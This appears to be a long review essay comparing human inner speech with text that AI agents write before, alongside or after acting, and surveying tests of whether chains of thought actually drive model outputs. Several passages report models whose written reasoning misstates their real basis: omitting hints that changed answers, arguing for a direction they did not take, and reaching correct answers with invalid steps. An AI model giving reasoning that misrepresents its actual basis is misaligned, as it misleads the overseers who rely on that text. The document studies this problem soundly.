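Some thinking may be hard to report because it was never in words. The psychologists Russell Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey used a beeper to sample people's thoughts and found that people sometimes report "unsymbolized thinking", a definite thought without awareness of any words, images or other symbols. In their 2008 study it occurred in a little over a fifth of the samples, almost as often as inner speech.

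Unsymbolized thinking may still involve language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Martínez-Manrique and Vicente that it is inner speech that stops early, when a person has formed the message but not the words. People can't settle this by introspection, because they notice what they are thinking about, not how the brain represents it.

People also differ in how much inner speech they report. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little did worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhymed, so the self-reports corresponded to a real difference. But they were no worse at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought people do partly by giving themselves silent instructions. Those who reported little may have switched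 tasks in some other way, or used inner speech without noticing.

Brain damage provides evidence that doesn't depend on what people notice about their own thinking. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men had great difficulty with grammar and some difficulty with number words, but they could still calculate, even when a problem contained brackets. Adults can therefore do at least some structured reasoning with very little language. But the men had learned arithmetic before they lost their language, so the study doesn't show that people could learn it without words.

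### Whether inner speech is part of thinking

Even if people can reason without words, several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that inner speech sometimes does more than express finished thoughts. Wade Munroe gives the example of a person who repeats "six" during a long sum. He argues that working memory keeps only the sound of the word, so the person has to interpret it when they need the number again, and the sum depends on that step. Munroe also argues that a sentence in inner speech can itself be a judgement if it comes with a feeling of being right, because it can then end deliberation and lead the person to act.

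Nikola Kompa defines inner speech more broadly, as any mental episode that makes substantial use of the system for producing speech. On this definition, a thought with a meaning and a grammatical structure is inner speech even if the person never becomes conscious of it. Kompa rejects the idea of a separate mental language for such thoughts. The men with aphasia are hard to explain on this view, unless arithmetic has a structure of its own that doesn't depend on the speech system. Even if Kompa is right, thinking wouldn't be much easier to report, since people can't repeat unconscious inner speech aloud.

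Peter Carruthers once held that people think in inner speech, but now believes that judgements and decisions are always unconscious. He says people learn what they have decided by interpreting their own inner speech, much as they would interpret someone else's words. They also use other clues, such as noticing themselves linger over a particular box of cereal in a shop. These interpretations can be wrong. Choice blindness fits this view well, since people saw a photograph in their hand, took it to be the one they had chosen, and found reasons that made sense of the choice. But the result also fits Ericsson and Simon's model, in which people make inferences when they don't remember. In addition, the choice blindness result involves reasons that people gave after choosing, whereas Carruthers's claim also covers what people believe about their thinking while it is happening.

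If Carruthers is right, people have more evidence about their own thoughts than a listener has, because they keep much of their inner speech to themselves, but even for them it is only evidence. If Munroe is right, some of the words are steps in the thinking itself, though not necessarily all of the steps. The philosopher Keith Frankish describes someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. They ask themselves "What will it be like?", then think "Henry will probably be there", and finally "I can't face that; I won't go". Each sentence helps to produce the next, and Frankish counts them all as part of the decision. But between the first and second sentences, the person has remembered earlier parties without putting them into words, and they never say what is wrong with Henry.

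## How artificial agents are made to talk to themselves

The developers of an artificial agent choose when it produces text and which of its components receive that text, whereas psychologists have to work out from indirect evidence what part a sentence such as "I can't face that; I won't go" plays in a person's thinking. The developers' choices limit what the text can show about how the agent plans. If the components that control the agent's actions never receive the text, it cannot be a step in the planning, however well it describes the result.

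Let $o$ stand for what the agent observes, $m$ for the text and $a$ for the action. Designs differ in where they put the text:

- The agent can write before it acts, and its policy then receives the text: $m = f(o)$ and $a = g(o, m)$.
- The agent can produce text alongside the action, without using the text to choose the action: $m = f(o)$ and $a = g(o)$.
- A program can turn some other record of the episode, $r$, into words: $m = h(r)$.

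The text can affect the action it accompanies only if the agent writes it before acting. Even then, $g$ also receives $o$, so its output may not depend on $m$, just as a language model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought.

### Writing before acting

An early robot of this kind came from Google. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, took their idea from what people say to themselves when they try to unlock a door: "no, wait, it doesn't fit, I'll try another one". Their system works in a loop:

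1. A person gives the robot an instruction, such as putting two blocks in a bowl.
2. A language model, the planner, writes the next step, such as "pick up the purple block".
3. The robot carries out this step with a skill it has already learned.
4. Other components report in words whether the skill succeeded and which objects are in view, and the software adds these reports to the text.
5. The planner reads the longer text and writes another step, until it writes that the task is done.

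In one run, the experimenters made the purple block too heavy to lift. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot finished the task.

Huang and colleagues tested a real robot arm on stacking blocks and sorting fruit from bottles. It succeeded in 20% of runs when the planner received only a list of objects at the start, and in 90% when the planner received an updated list and a report of success or failure after every step. In 120 trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, feedback raised the success rate from 30.8% to 60.4%, and helped most when people deliberately made the robot's skills fail.

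However, the planners in the comparison systems also wrote out their steps. The feedback loop added information about the world, and in the kitchen a person supplied some of it by listing the objects. A robot can pick up a block it has dropped whether it learns of the drop from a sentence or a number. The results therefore show that feedback is useful, but not that a robot benefits from talking to itself.

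The planner's text is a fairly good but incomplete guide to which skill the robot will use next. In the kitchen, the software also used estimates of how well each skill would work in the robot's current position, which never appeared in the text. A step such as "pick up the purple block" also doesn't describe how the arm moves. The planner could also fail to use the text it was given, and it sometimes proposed handling objects that were not there.

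### Learning to write by imitation

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent from scratch to write and act. The agent moves through a simulated grid of nine rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors, and can open a locked door only with a key of the same colour. At each step, the agent's Thought Generator writes a sentence such as "open red door to explore". Its Action Generator then chooses a move based on this sentence, the mission and what the agent has seen.

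The agent learned from a million episodes by a hand-coded program that can solve any of these missions. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal states into sentences. They then trained the agent to reduce this quantity, added up over the moments $t$ of each episode:

$$-\alpha \log f(m_t \mid o_{\le t}, m_{<t}) - \log g(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, m_t)$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ includes the mission and everything seen so far, $m_{<t}$ contains the earlier sentences, and $\alpha$, which Hu and Clune set to 2, is the weight on the words. The first term is large when the agent gives low probability to the solver's sentence, and the second when it gives low probability to the solver's move.

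Neither term measures whether the sentence explains the move. The sentences accurately described the solver because the rules derived them from the states that controlled it. The agent learns to write the same sentences but works out its moves in its own way, so they may not accurately describe the agent.

The agent completed 96.2% of new missions, compared with 91.2% for a second agent that learned only from the solver's moves. Giving the second agent about as many parameters as the first and twice as many episodes raised its score only to 92.7%. Hu and Clune also trained their own design without the solver's sentences, so that its two parts passed raw numbers to each other instead of words, and it scored 65.5%. Since this version did much worse than the second agent, its low score may reflect how hard it was to train more than the value of words.

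Before any action other than movement, the trained agent nearly always stated in a sentence what it was about to do. It could have done this even if the sentences had no effect on its actions. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Hu and Clune replaced the agent's sentences with the solver's. The agent then performed almost perfectly, even on very hard missions, so the Action Generator must have been using the words.

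The text also helped Hu and Clune find a fault in an early version, which would stick with a wrong thought. One agent kept trying to pick up the same blue box from step 53 until it ran out of time at step 2,880. They realised that they had trained the Action Generator only with the solver's correct sentences, so the agent had never practised recovering from its own mistakes. When they gradually replaced the solver's sentences with the agent's own during training, the agent learned to try something else.

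### Robots that mix words with images and vectors

Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In *VLA-Thinker* (2026), the model writes a reasoning step and a request to a visual tool. The tool returns new visual evidence, which the software adds to the reasoning trace. A controller then determines whether the model should reason further or act. The model can therefore choose what to look at, which the planner in Inner Monologue mostly couldn't do. But some of its evidence is visual, so someone who reads only the words misses part of it.

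*APIVOT* (2026) describes a planner whose reasoning trace alternates between words and "visual thoughts", which are blocks of visual tokens. The words mainly help it choose among actions such as opening, picking and placing, while the visual thoughts help it decide exactly where to put things. A person who read only the words might learn that the robot was about to put down a cup, but not where.

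In other designs, the words affect the action only through the network's internal states. The model in *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) writes out how the scene should change and which movements would produce that change. The software then converts the internal state at the end of this text into a vector (a list of numbers). The stage that generates the future scene receives the reasoning only through this vector. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) similarly passes internal states from its reasoning steps to the part that controls the robot, and MIMIC, another system, compresses inner speech into a vector. Changing a word in the reasoning text would probably change the vector, so the words can still affect the action. But the vector may also contain information that the words leave out.

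*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) goes further and replaces the words with "continuous thoughts", which are not in a natural language. It argues that language is too coarse for controlling movement, because a robot may make many batches of movements during one reasoning step, so the text is only weakly connected to the movement the robot needs now. This argument is good for fine control but much weaker for choosing between two keys.

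### Notes that arrive after the reply

When the text is written can matter as much as the route it takes. In *MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025), a chatbot component called the Talker answers the user immediately. A second component then writes notes on the user's goals, on its own reasoning and on facts to remember. A third combines these notes with the previous summary into a new first-person summary of at most 3,000 tokens, without access to the conversation itself. The Talker reads this summary when it next replies.

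Hsing tested seven language models on 337 conversations in which the model had to remember something important for the user's safety. The average success rate was 69% without the notes and summaries and 84% with them. Summaries alone raised every model's success rate, by 5 to 20 percentage points, and six of the seven models did better with both than with either alone. These results are better evidence that self-directed text helps than those from Inner Monologue, because the extra text came from the model and contained no new information about the user. But the models also did more computation when they wrote more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

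In one of Hsing's examples, a user says that avalanches trigger their post-traumatic stress and later asks about backcountry skiing in the Alps. The notes on this question express alarm and suggest that the user may be behaving self-destructively. In this design, the Talker answers before those notes are written, so they can influence only later replies. Someone who saw the notes beside the reply in a log could easily mistake the notes for the reasons behind the reply.

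### Text alongside the action

Text can also help an agent learn without playing any part in its later actions. In *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) first trained a separate module to describe what an agent saw in a simulated playroom, using 78,000 captioned images and about two billion uncaptioned frames. They then trained the agent to imitate people carrying out instructions in the playroom. During this training, the agent also had to produce the module's captions and judge whether a given caption matched what it saw.

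The training changed components that the agent also used to choose its actions, but the trained agent could act without first writing or reading a caption.

To test what the captions contributed, Yan and colleagues removed all 9,344 episodes with instructions about drums from the agent's training. Without captions, the agent did poorly when they asked it to lift a drum or name its colour. When the caption module had learned from 585 captions that mentioned drums, the agent did about 70% as well as one trained on the missing episodes. With only 150 such captions, it did almost as well at naming the colour and slightly worse at lifting.

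Fernyhough and Borghi question whether speech of this kind causes the improvements that researchers report. Here the answer depends on when the speech occurs. Training on captions improved the agent, since agents trained with and without them performed very differently. But if the trained agent produced the caption "I can see a drum" just before lifting one, deleting the caption would not affect the lifting. The caption would describe the scene and give no reason for the action. A wrong caption might still be a sign that the agent is about to make a mistake, because it uses some of the same components to describe a drum and to find one.

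### Words made from a record

In the remaining design, the words come from a record of the agent's behaviour rather than from its reasoning. *Behaviora* (Nyman, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated arm that touches a ball on a table. The program stores the movement as a series of coded components, from reaching to touching. It also stores a style, such as "ballet dancer" or "small child", and a level of confidence. Fixed rules use the confidence level to set how much the arm hesitates, how closely it approaches the ball and how firmly it touches it.

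Nyman wrote sentences in advance and linked them to components of the episode, and the program displays them while the arm moves. One is "I am not fully certain of the distance yet". This is partly right, because the arm behaves differently when its confidence is low. But the demonstration includes no sensing, so the arm has no distance estimate to be uncertain about. Nyman supplied distance as the reason for the low confidence, and a viewer couldn't tell that from the sentence.

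Nyman suggests that a language model could write such sentences from the record instead. They would probably sound more natural, but the model might add reasons that are not in the record. Nyman also says that this kind of explicit record does not reveal the hidden reasoning of an AI model.

The text translated from the internal states of the solver behind Thought Cloning was an accurate account of its reasoning, because those states controlled its moves and the translation rules added nothing to them. The same method is much harder to apply to a neural network, whose internal states carry no labels such as "open red door".

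### From other people's words to one's own

These systems mostly get their words from developers, human text or a solver, whereas on Vygotsky's account children get theirs from conversation. *Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (Joublin, Ceravola and Sandu, 2024) applies a simple version of Vygotsky's idea to a virtual receptionist. The receptionist uses the same sentence templates to understand visitors and to speak. It can also address a sentence to itself, which triggers the same routine as if a visitor had said it. The sentence therefore affects what the receptionist does. It identifies what started the routine, but not why the receptionist gave itself that instruction.

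The receptionist's designers wrote its templates and rules by hand. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents learn from people instead. Autotelic agents set their own goals, and Colas and colleagues think that existing ones set goals that are too concrete and too close to what they have already experienced. The proposed agent would live among people who describe things, explain them and give advice. It would first learn to use what they say, then learn to produce similar advice for itself when alone. It would use this advice to direct its attention, divide up tasks and imagine new goals.

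Colas and colleagues support the proposal with results from other researchers. For instance, agents that had learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table could then grasp green objects without further training. This is evidence that instructions in language help agents generalise, but people or programs supplied those instructions, so it is not evidence about advice that an agent gives itself.

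Buckner argues that a language model has no single point of view because it has learned from the writing of millions of people. On its own it also lacks lasting memories, stable goals and a way to hold a long plan together. A chatbot may reply angrily to a user's insult, but the anger disappears if someone deletes the insult from its input. Buckner therefore proposes using a language model as only one component of an agent, to do the job that inner speech does in people. Other networks would handle perception, memory and imagination, and language would help coordinate them.

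Buckner's examples show that combining networks can be useful. One agent solved a box-pushing game with a component that predicted the results of its moves. But that component predicted images of the game, not words, so the example doesn't test the proposal about inner speech. An agent of the kind Buckner describes would also be harder to understand from its text alone. The language component could describe only what it received from the other components, and a decision might depend on a memory or an imagined scene that never reached the language component.

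### Robots that talk to themselves aloud

Some researchers want people to hear a robot's self-directed speech. Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella, at the University of Palermo, designed a robot that names what it perceives and hears its own words, which prompt it to retrieve related ideas from memory. Fernyhough and Borghi report that an agent built in this way had some success recognising itself in a mirror without being trained to. They also see its audible self-talk as an advantage, because researchers can examine which parts of its reasoning led to success. This claim is plausible for a robot that reasons by processing its own words.

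Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, studied how a robot's inner speech affects people. They asked 27 volunteers to work with a robot to set a table on a tablet, following rules of etiquette. The robot used a different voice and different lights when it talked to itself. The volunteers filled in one set of questionnaires before the session and another after it, fifteen days after the first.

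The average trust score rose from 65.70 to 68.91, an increase that was barely statistically significant. On scales from 1 to 5, ratings of how humanlike the robot was rose from 2.70 to 3.31, and ratings of its intelligence rose from 3.90 to 4.19. Ratings of its safety did not change.

The experimenters had planned a control group that would not hear the robot's self-talk, but the pandemic delayed it. Pipitone and colleagues acknowledge that people may have come to trust the robot simply because they had spent time with it.

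They also argue that self-talk makes a robot more transparent, and that people trust a robot more when they understand how and why it acts. But the experimenters used questionnaires to ask volunteers about their trust in the robot, their impressions of it and their own self-talk, and did not test whether anyone could explain or predict what the robot would do. They could have asked volunteers to predict how the robot would respond to a request that broke the rules, and compared those who had heard its self-talk with those who had not.

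The self-talk in this experiment could have misled people. To give everyone the same experience, the experimenters replaced the robot's usual way of producing inner speech with a script. If a volunteer insisted on putting the knife in the wrong place, the robot told itself "I don't want to disappoint him" and then agreed. It agreed because it was following the script, not because it had weighed up anyone's disappointment. A person who believed the line might trust the robot more because they misunderstood why it agreed.

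### Whether to call it inner speech

If such text resembled what people say to themselves, that would be one reason to call it inner speech, or at least private speech. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the mix of GPT-4o's remarks correlated at 0.93 with that of 18 children in free play but at 0.01 with that of 32 children who had a set goal. The two groups of children correlated at only 0.13 with each other, so a low correlation with one group can't show that the model's speech is unlike children's in general. Liang and colleagues reasonably suggest that the kind of task matters more than whether the speaker is a child or a model.

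The high correlation isn't strong evidence of similarity either. It rests on only ten categories, and one large category shared by two sets of data can produce much of a correlation. Descriptions of the surroundings or the task made up 48.8% of GPT-4o's remarks and were also very common among the children in free play. None of GPT-4o's remarks fell outside the main categories, as a remark unrelated to the task would. Such remarks made up 4.2% of speech in one group of children and 20.6% in the other.

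In a small further experiment, Liang and colleagues asked an older model to recall lists of 100 to 300 items. It sometimes added comments such as "as best you can", which it didn't do with lists of seven. The researchers compare this to the way children talk to themselves more when a task is hard. But a language model may also stray into other text when it loses track of a long list, and they did not test whether the comments improved its recall.

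The philosophers Mann and Gregory (2024), whose work Liang and colleagues summarise, are more doubtful. They gave another language model, text-davinci-003, questions about inner speech and tasks such as judging rhymes. Its output included the claim that it had inner speech, and it did well on some tasks, but its rhyme judgments were inconsistent for made-up words and its explanations were contradictory. Mann and Gregory argue that a system that predicts the next word could do all this without inner speech.

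A language model predicts the next word, and it could have learned from human writing to say that it has a silent inner voice. This is a good reason not to believe such a claim, but it is less relevant to text that an agent writes and then uses. The planner in Inner Monologue also predicts the next word, and its predictions determine which skills the robot tries.

Fernyhough and Borghi think that whether an agent's speech resembles a person's experience of inner speech will probably remain an open question until there is a conscious AI. The speech's effects are easier to study. They describe a computer model of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. By disabling parts of the model, researchers found that inner speech made it more flexible. If inner speech is language that helps to direct what its speaker does, the term fits the sentences in Thought Cloning better than the captions that Yan and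 colleagues call "intra-agent speech".

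## Testing whether an agent's words affect what it does

An experimenter can test whether an agent's words direct what it does by changing the text while keeping the observation the same, as in the red key example. The experimenter then compares the action $g(o, m)$ with $g(o, m')$, where $m'$ is the changed text. Hu and Clune did something similar when they replaced their agent's sentences with the solver's. Many agents act partly at random, so the experimenter has to run both versions many times and compare how often each action occurs.

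### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the text

Most of the methods come from work on chains of thought that lead to an answer rather than an action. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) applies four of them to a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic language model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested this by cutting a model's chain of thought off after each sentence and asking for the answer at once. Having a chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. If cutting the text leaves the answer the same, the missing sentences did not determine it, although the model may have needed the sentences before the cut. If the answer changes, the missing text affected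 it, but not necessarily through its content, because a shorter text also gives the network fewer forward passes.

Better accuracy was a poor guide to whether the text affected the answers. On a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting it short changed the answers more than it did on any other set except algebra.

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the original model's reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model clearly used the altered number. It calculated 6%, found that this was not one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. When an error doesn't change the answer, the result is harder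 to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters. A model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of the chain of thought, and accuracy stayed about the same on almost every set of questions. So the original wording probably didn't contain hidden information that the model being tested needed. However, accuracy would also stay the same if that model didn't use its text at all, so this result is informative only for tasks where the other tests show that the text matters, such as the algebra problems.

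Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, and found that the dots did not improve accuracy. For this model, extra forward passes alone did not explain the benefit of writing out the reasoning, though other models may be able to use filler tokens for computation. Zaman and Srivastava instead replace the whole chain with a single "...". This removes most of the forward passes as well as the words, so if the answer changes, either loss could be the cause.

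The results also differed by model size. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing anything first.

### Results from newer models

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) gave four recent models 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Each model answered each problem twice, once after thinking step by step and once with only the final number. The two answers differed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are rough measures of how much the models rely on their written reasoning, because asking for a bare number may change how a model approaches the problem. The figure for Claude rose to 89% when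 Mehta sampled five chains of thought per problem instead of one. Mehta tested each chain the same way, so the number of chains should have made little difference. Something else probably affected the measurement.

Other experiments vary how much a model writes. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 decision problems designed to produce biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Claude Haiku 4.5's biases did not reliably shrink as its writing increased from nothing to an average of about 620 tokens. Asking models to restate the numbers in the problem before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested for it, but with so few problems the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This suggests that what a model writes can matter more than how much, although the added instruction changed the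 prompt as well as what the models wrote.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that text inserted late in a model's reasoning had less effect than text inserted at the beginning. An experiment that changes only the last few sentences could therefore underestimate how much the model relies on its written reasoning.

### How much of the effect runs through the words

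Even if an agent's text has some effect, the agent may get most of its information directly from the observation. Suppose that an agent comes to a fork where a sign points left or right. It writes "left" or "right" and then moves. An experimenter who can change both the sign and the text finds that the agent goes left with these probabilities:

| | Text is "left" | Text is "right" |
|---|---|---|
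| Sign points left | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Sign points right | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Without interference, the agent always writes the direction on the sign. Someone who only watches it will therefore see the 0.9 and the 0.1, and can work out that the sign has a total effect of 0.8. But they will never see the other two numbers, however long they watch, so they can't tell how much of this effect runs through the words. The experimenter can find out by leaving the sign pointing left and changing the text to "right", and then changing the sign as well:

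$$\underbrace{0.9 - 0.1}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{(0.9 - 0.7)}_{\text{through the words}} + \underbrace{(0.7 - 0.1)}_{\text{bypassing the words}} \;=\; 0.2 + 0.6$$

A quarter of the sign's effect on the agent's movement occurs because the sign changes the agent's words, which then change the movement. This kind of calculation is called mediation analysis because it treats the words as a possible mediator.

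In this example, changing the text makes a difference of 0.2 whichever way the sign points. In real agents, the difference may vary with the situation. If the 0.7 were 0.2 instead, changing the text would make a difference of 0.7 when the sign points left and 0.2 when it points right. The share that runs through the words would then depend on the situation, and a single figure for it would be misleading.

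A trace can leave out influences that affect what an agent does without passing through its words. For instance, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that reasoning models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers.

### Cars that explain their driving

Some driving models write an explanation, such as a plan to slow down for a pedestrian, before they produce a path for the car. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several such models on about 50,000 scenes from recorded drives. One model, trained to write its reasoning before planning, scored 92.56 for its plans over the next three seconds. Another, trained only to plan, scored 92.58. A third, trained without written reasoning or camera images, scored 92.92. All three received a text description of the car's speed, recent movements and route. A model that wrote its reasoning and received the images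 but not this description scored only 54.56.

These comparisons show only that learning to write did not improve planning, so Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The model's score hardly changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they used a version trained with further reinforcement learning and reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded movements. In every case they inspected, the model planned to go the opposite way but still wrote arguments for the original direction.

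Song and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and not a cause of the plan. The evidence is convincing for these models, but the task left little room for reasoning to affect the plan, because a car's speed and recent movements largely determine where it will be within three seconds.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models that other researchers had built. They changed each model's text and measured how far its planned path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by paraphrasing alone, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

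For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path an average of 15.7% as far as blanking the cameras did, while changing the text's meaning moved it only 3.3% as far. The paths of these models seem to depend more on having some text in the right place than on its content. Content mattered more in a third model, Alpamayo-1.5, where changes of meaning moved the path 14.5% to 19.5% as far as blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call even this a weak connection, but blanking the cameras removes everything the car can see, so moving the path up to about a fifth as far with one sentence is a considerable effect.

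They also checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text gave a direction of left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of drives, so the text described the direction well even though its content hardly affected the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text did affect the path, but the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, so the text did not predict which side the car would end up on. Some of the mismatches may come from the road's shape, since a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

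Better text can nonetheless make Alpamayo-1.5 drive better. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict, from the camera images and an unfinished text, whether the finished text would be correct. Whenever this second model predicted an error, their software made the driving model more likely to choose words that the second model rated highly. The share of texts that an AI judge considered correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Only the driving model's choice of words was changed, so the improvement must have come through the text. The driving model wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the car slowed more after them. The model may act on what it writes about speed more reliably than on what it writes about direction.

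Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This result may differ so much from Song and colleagues' because a navigation decision can be a short command, which the model could copy from the reasoning, while a path is a series of positions.

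Lin and colleagues also trained models to decide first and explain afterwards. These models did better at driving and handling objects than models that explained first or did not explain at all. Because each explanation came after the decision, it could not have affected that decision. Developers may therefore have to choose between the best performance and text that affects what the agent does.

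### Robots that handle objects

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, carried out an experiment much like the one with the sign. They used DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a few sentences before each batch of ten movements, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They swapped the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They made this change in the instruction, in the policy's own text, or in both, and ran 600 episodes of each combination. The robot completed the original task this often:

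| | Text names the right objects | Text names the wrong objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Wrong instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

The total effect is 85.8 percentage points. With the wrong instruction, correct text raised success by 47.8 points, more than half of the total. With the right instruction, wrong text reduced success by 20.8 points, about a quarter of the total. The text's share of the effect therefore depended on the instruction, perhaps because the policy relies more on its text when the instruction makes no sense. These shares are approximate because Trinh and colleagues didn't choose the wrong names in exactly the same way for the instruction and the text.

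Before giving the robot correct text with a wrong instruction, Trinh and colleagues predicted that its success rate would be within 5 to 15 points of normal. It was 38 points below normal. The text clearly affected what the robot did, but much less than they expected.

Karnik and colleagues tested the same policy and found that altering or removing its text had no clear effect on success. In 100 episodes, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 91% when they inverted its statements about what to do next, 90% when they replaced the text with gibberish, and 91% when they removed it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The text did affect individual movements, since removing it changed the command to the gripper about 19% of the time. But the movements often didn't match the words. When the policy wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three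 times as often as it opened.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues' ten tasks all took place in the same scene, so the robot could learn what to do only from words. In three other sets of tasks, where the robot could learn more from the scene or where the tasks were all alike, swapping object names in the text reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues used a wider range of tasks and always gave the right instruction, so the policy could usually manage without its text. The kind of change also matters, since swapping object names did the most damage of the seven changes that Trinh and colleagues tried.

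*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that written reasoning helps robots only when it is reliable, relevant to the action, and used in training in a way that shapes the policy's internal representations.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A text can affect the result even if its steps are wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has found models that write invalid steps but reach correct answers when planning routes through mazes and answering questions. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including members of this group, looked for the same pattern in grade-school mathematics.

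The researchers used a program that generates word problems and can check every step of a solution. In one problem, the solver must calculate how many organs there are in a salt marsh from the number of manatees in each marsh and the number of each kind of organ in each manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22, and 21 + 18 is 16. A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, calculates each one from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question.

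Puduppully and colleagues trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, more than in training, 31.6% did. Just over half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. For instance, a trace might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, and still reach the right total because both numbers happen to be 21.

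Some of these correct answers were probably luck. Of 4,096 problems with 23 operations, the model solved 1,626 with a valid trace. It also gave the right answer to 750 of the other 2,470, which is about 30%. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, which makes 0 a common answer. Luck could therefore account for perhaps half of these cases, but probably not all.

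Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad traces. One model, trained on traces that belonged to other problems, wrote irrelevant steps every time but still correctly answered 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations. A model trained to give only the answer got 87.6%, so the irrelevant steps weren't helping. The first model had apparently learned to find the answer without them.

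Other models learned from traces whose first sentences were scrambled. The model trained with the first 30% of sentences scrambled never wrote a valid trace, but it still solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for the model that wrote no trace. The invalid traces helped, presumably in part because the remaining sentences were in order.

An invalid trace may still be faithful if the model really added the manatees instead of the salivary glands. Puduppully and colleagues did not test this, but an experimenter could change the number of manatees in the text and see whether the answer changes.

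### Whether the text counts as reasoning

In a position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues urge researchers to stop "anthropomorphizing" the text a model produces before its answer as reasoning or thinking. Puduppully and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Developers usually reward reasoning models for correct answers, not valid steps, so training favours whatever text helps a model reach the answer. Features that look like signs of reasoning may also be copied from the training data.

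When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on solutions that calculated every quantity in these mathematics problems, the models did the same. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on the problems calculated only the quantities they needed, and took this as evidence of planning, but the solutions in that training data were just as concise.

They also took a model trained on concise solutions and changed the question at the end of a problem. The model sometimes still calculated quantities that only the original question required, but it did so in just 3.7% of its correct solutions to problems with 20 operations. In the rest it calculated only what the new question required, so the result weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't refute it.

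Experiments on individual sentences provide a reply. Researchers remove a sentence from a chain of thought, have the model continue from that point many times, and compare the resulting answers with those it gives when the sentence is there. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines the importance of a sentence $S_i$ as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability of each answer with the original sentence, and $p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$ is the probability of each answer when the model writes a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are the same.

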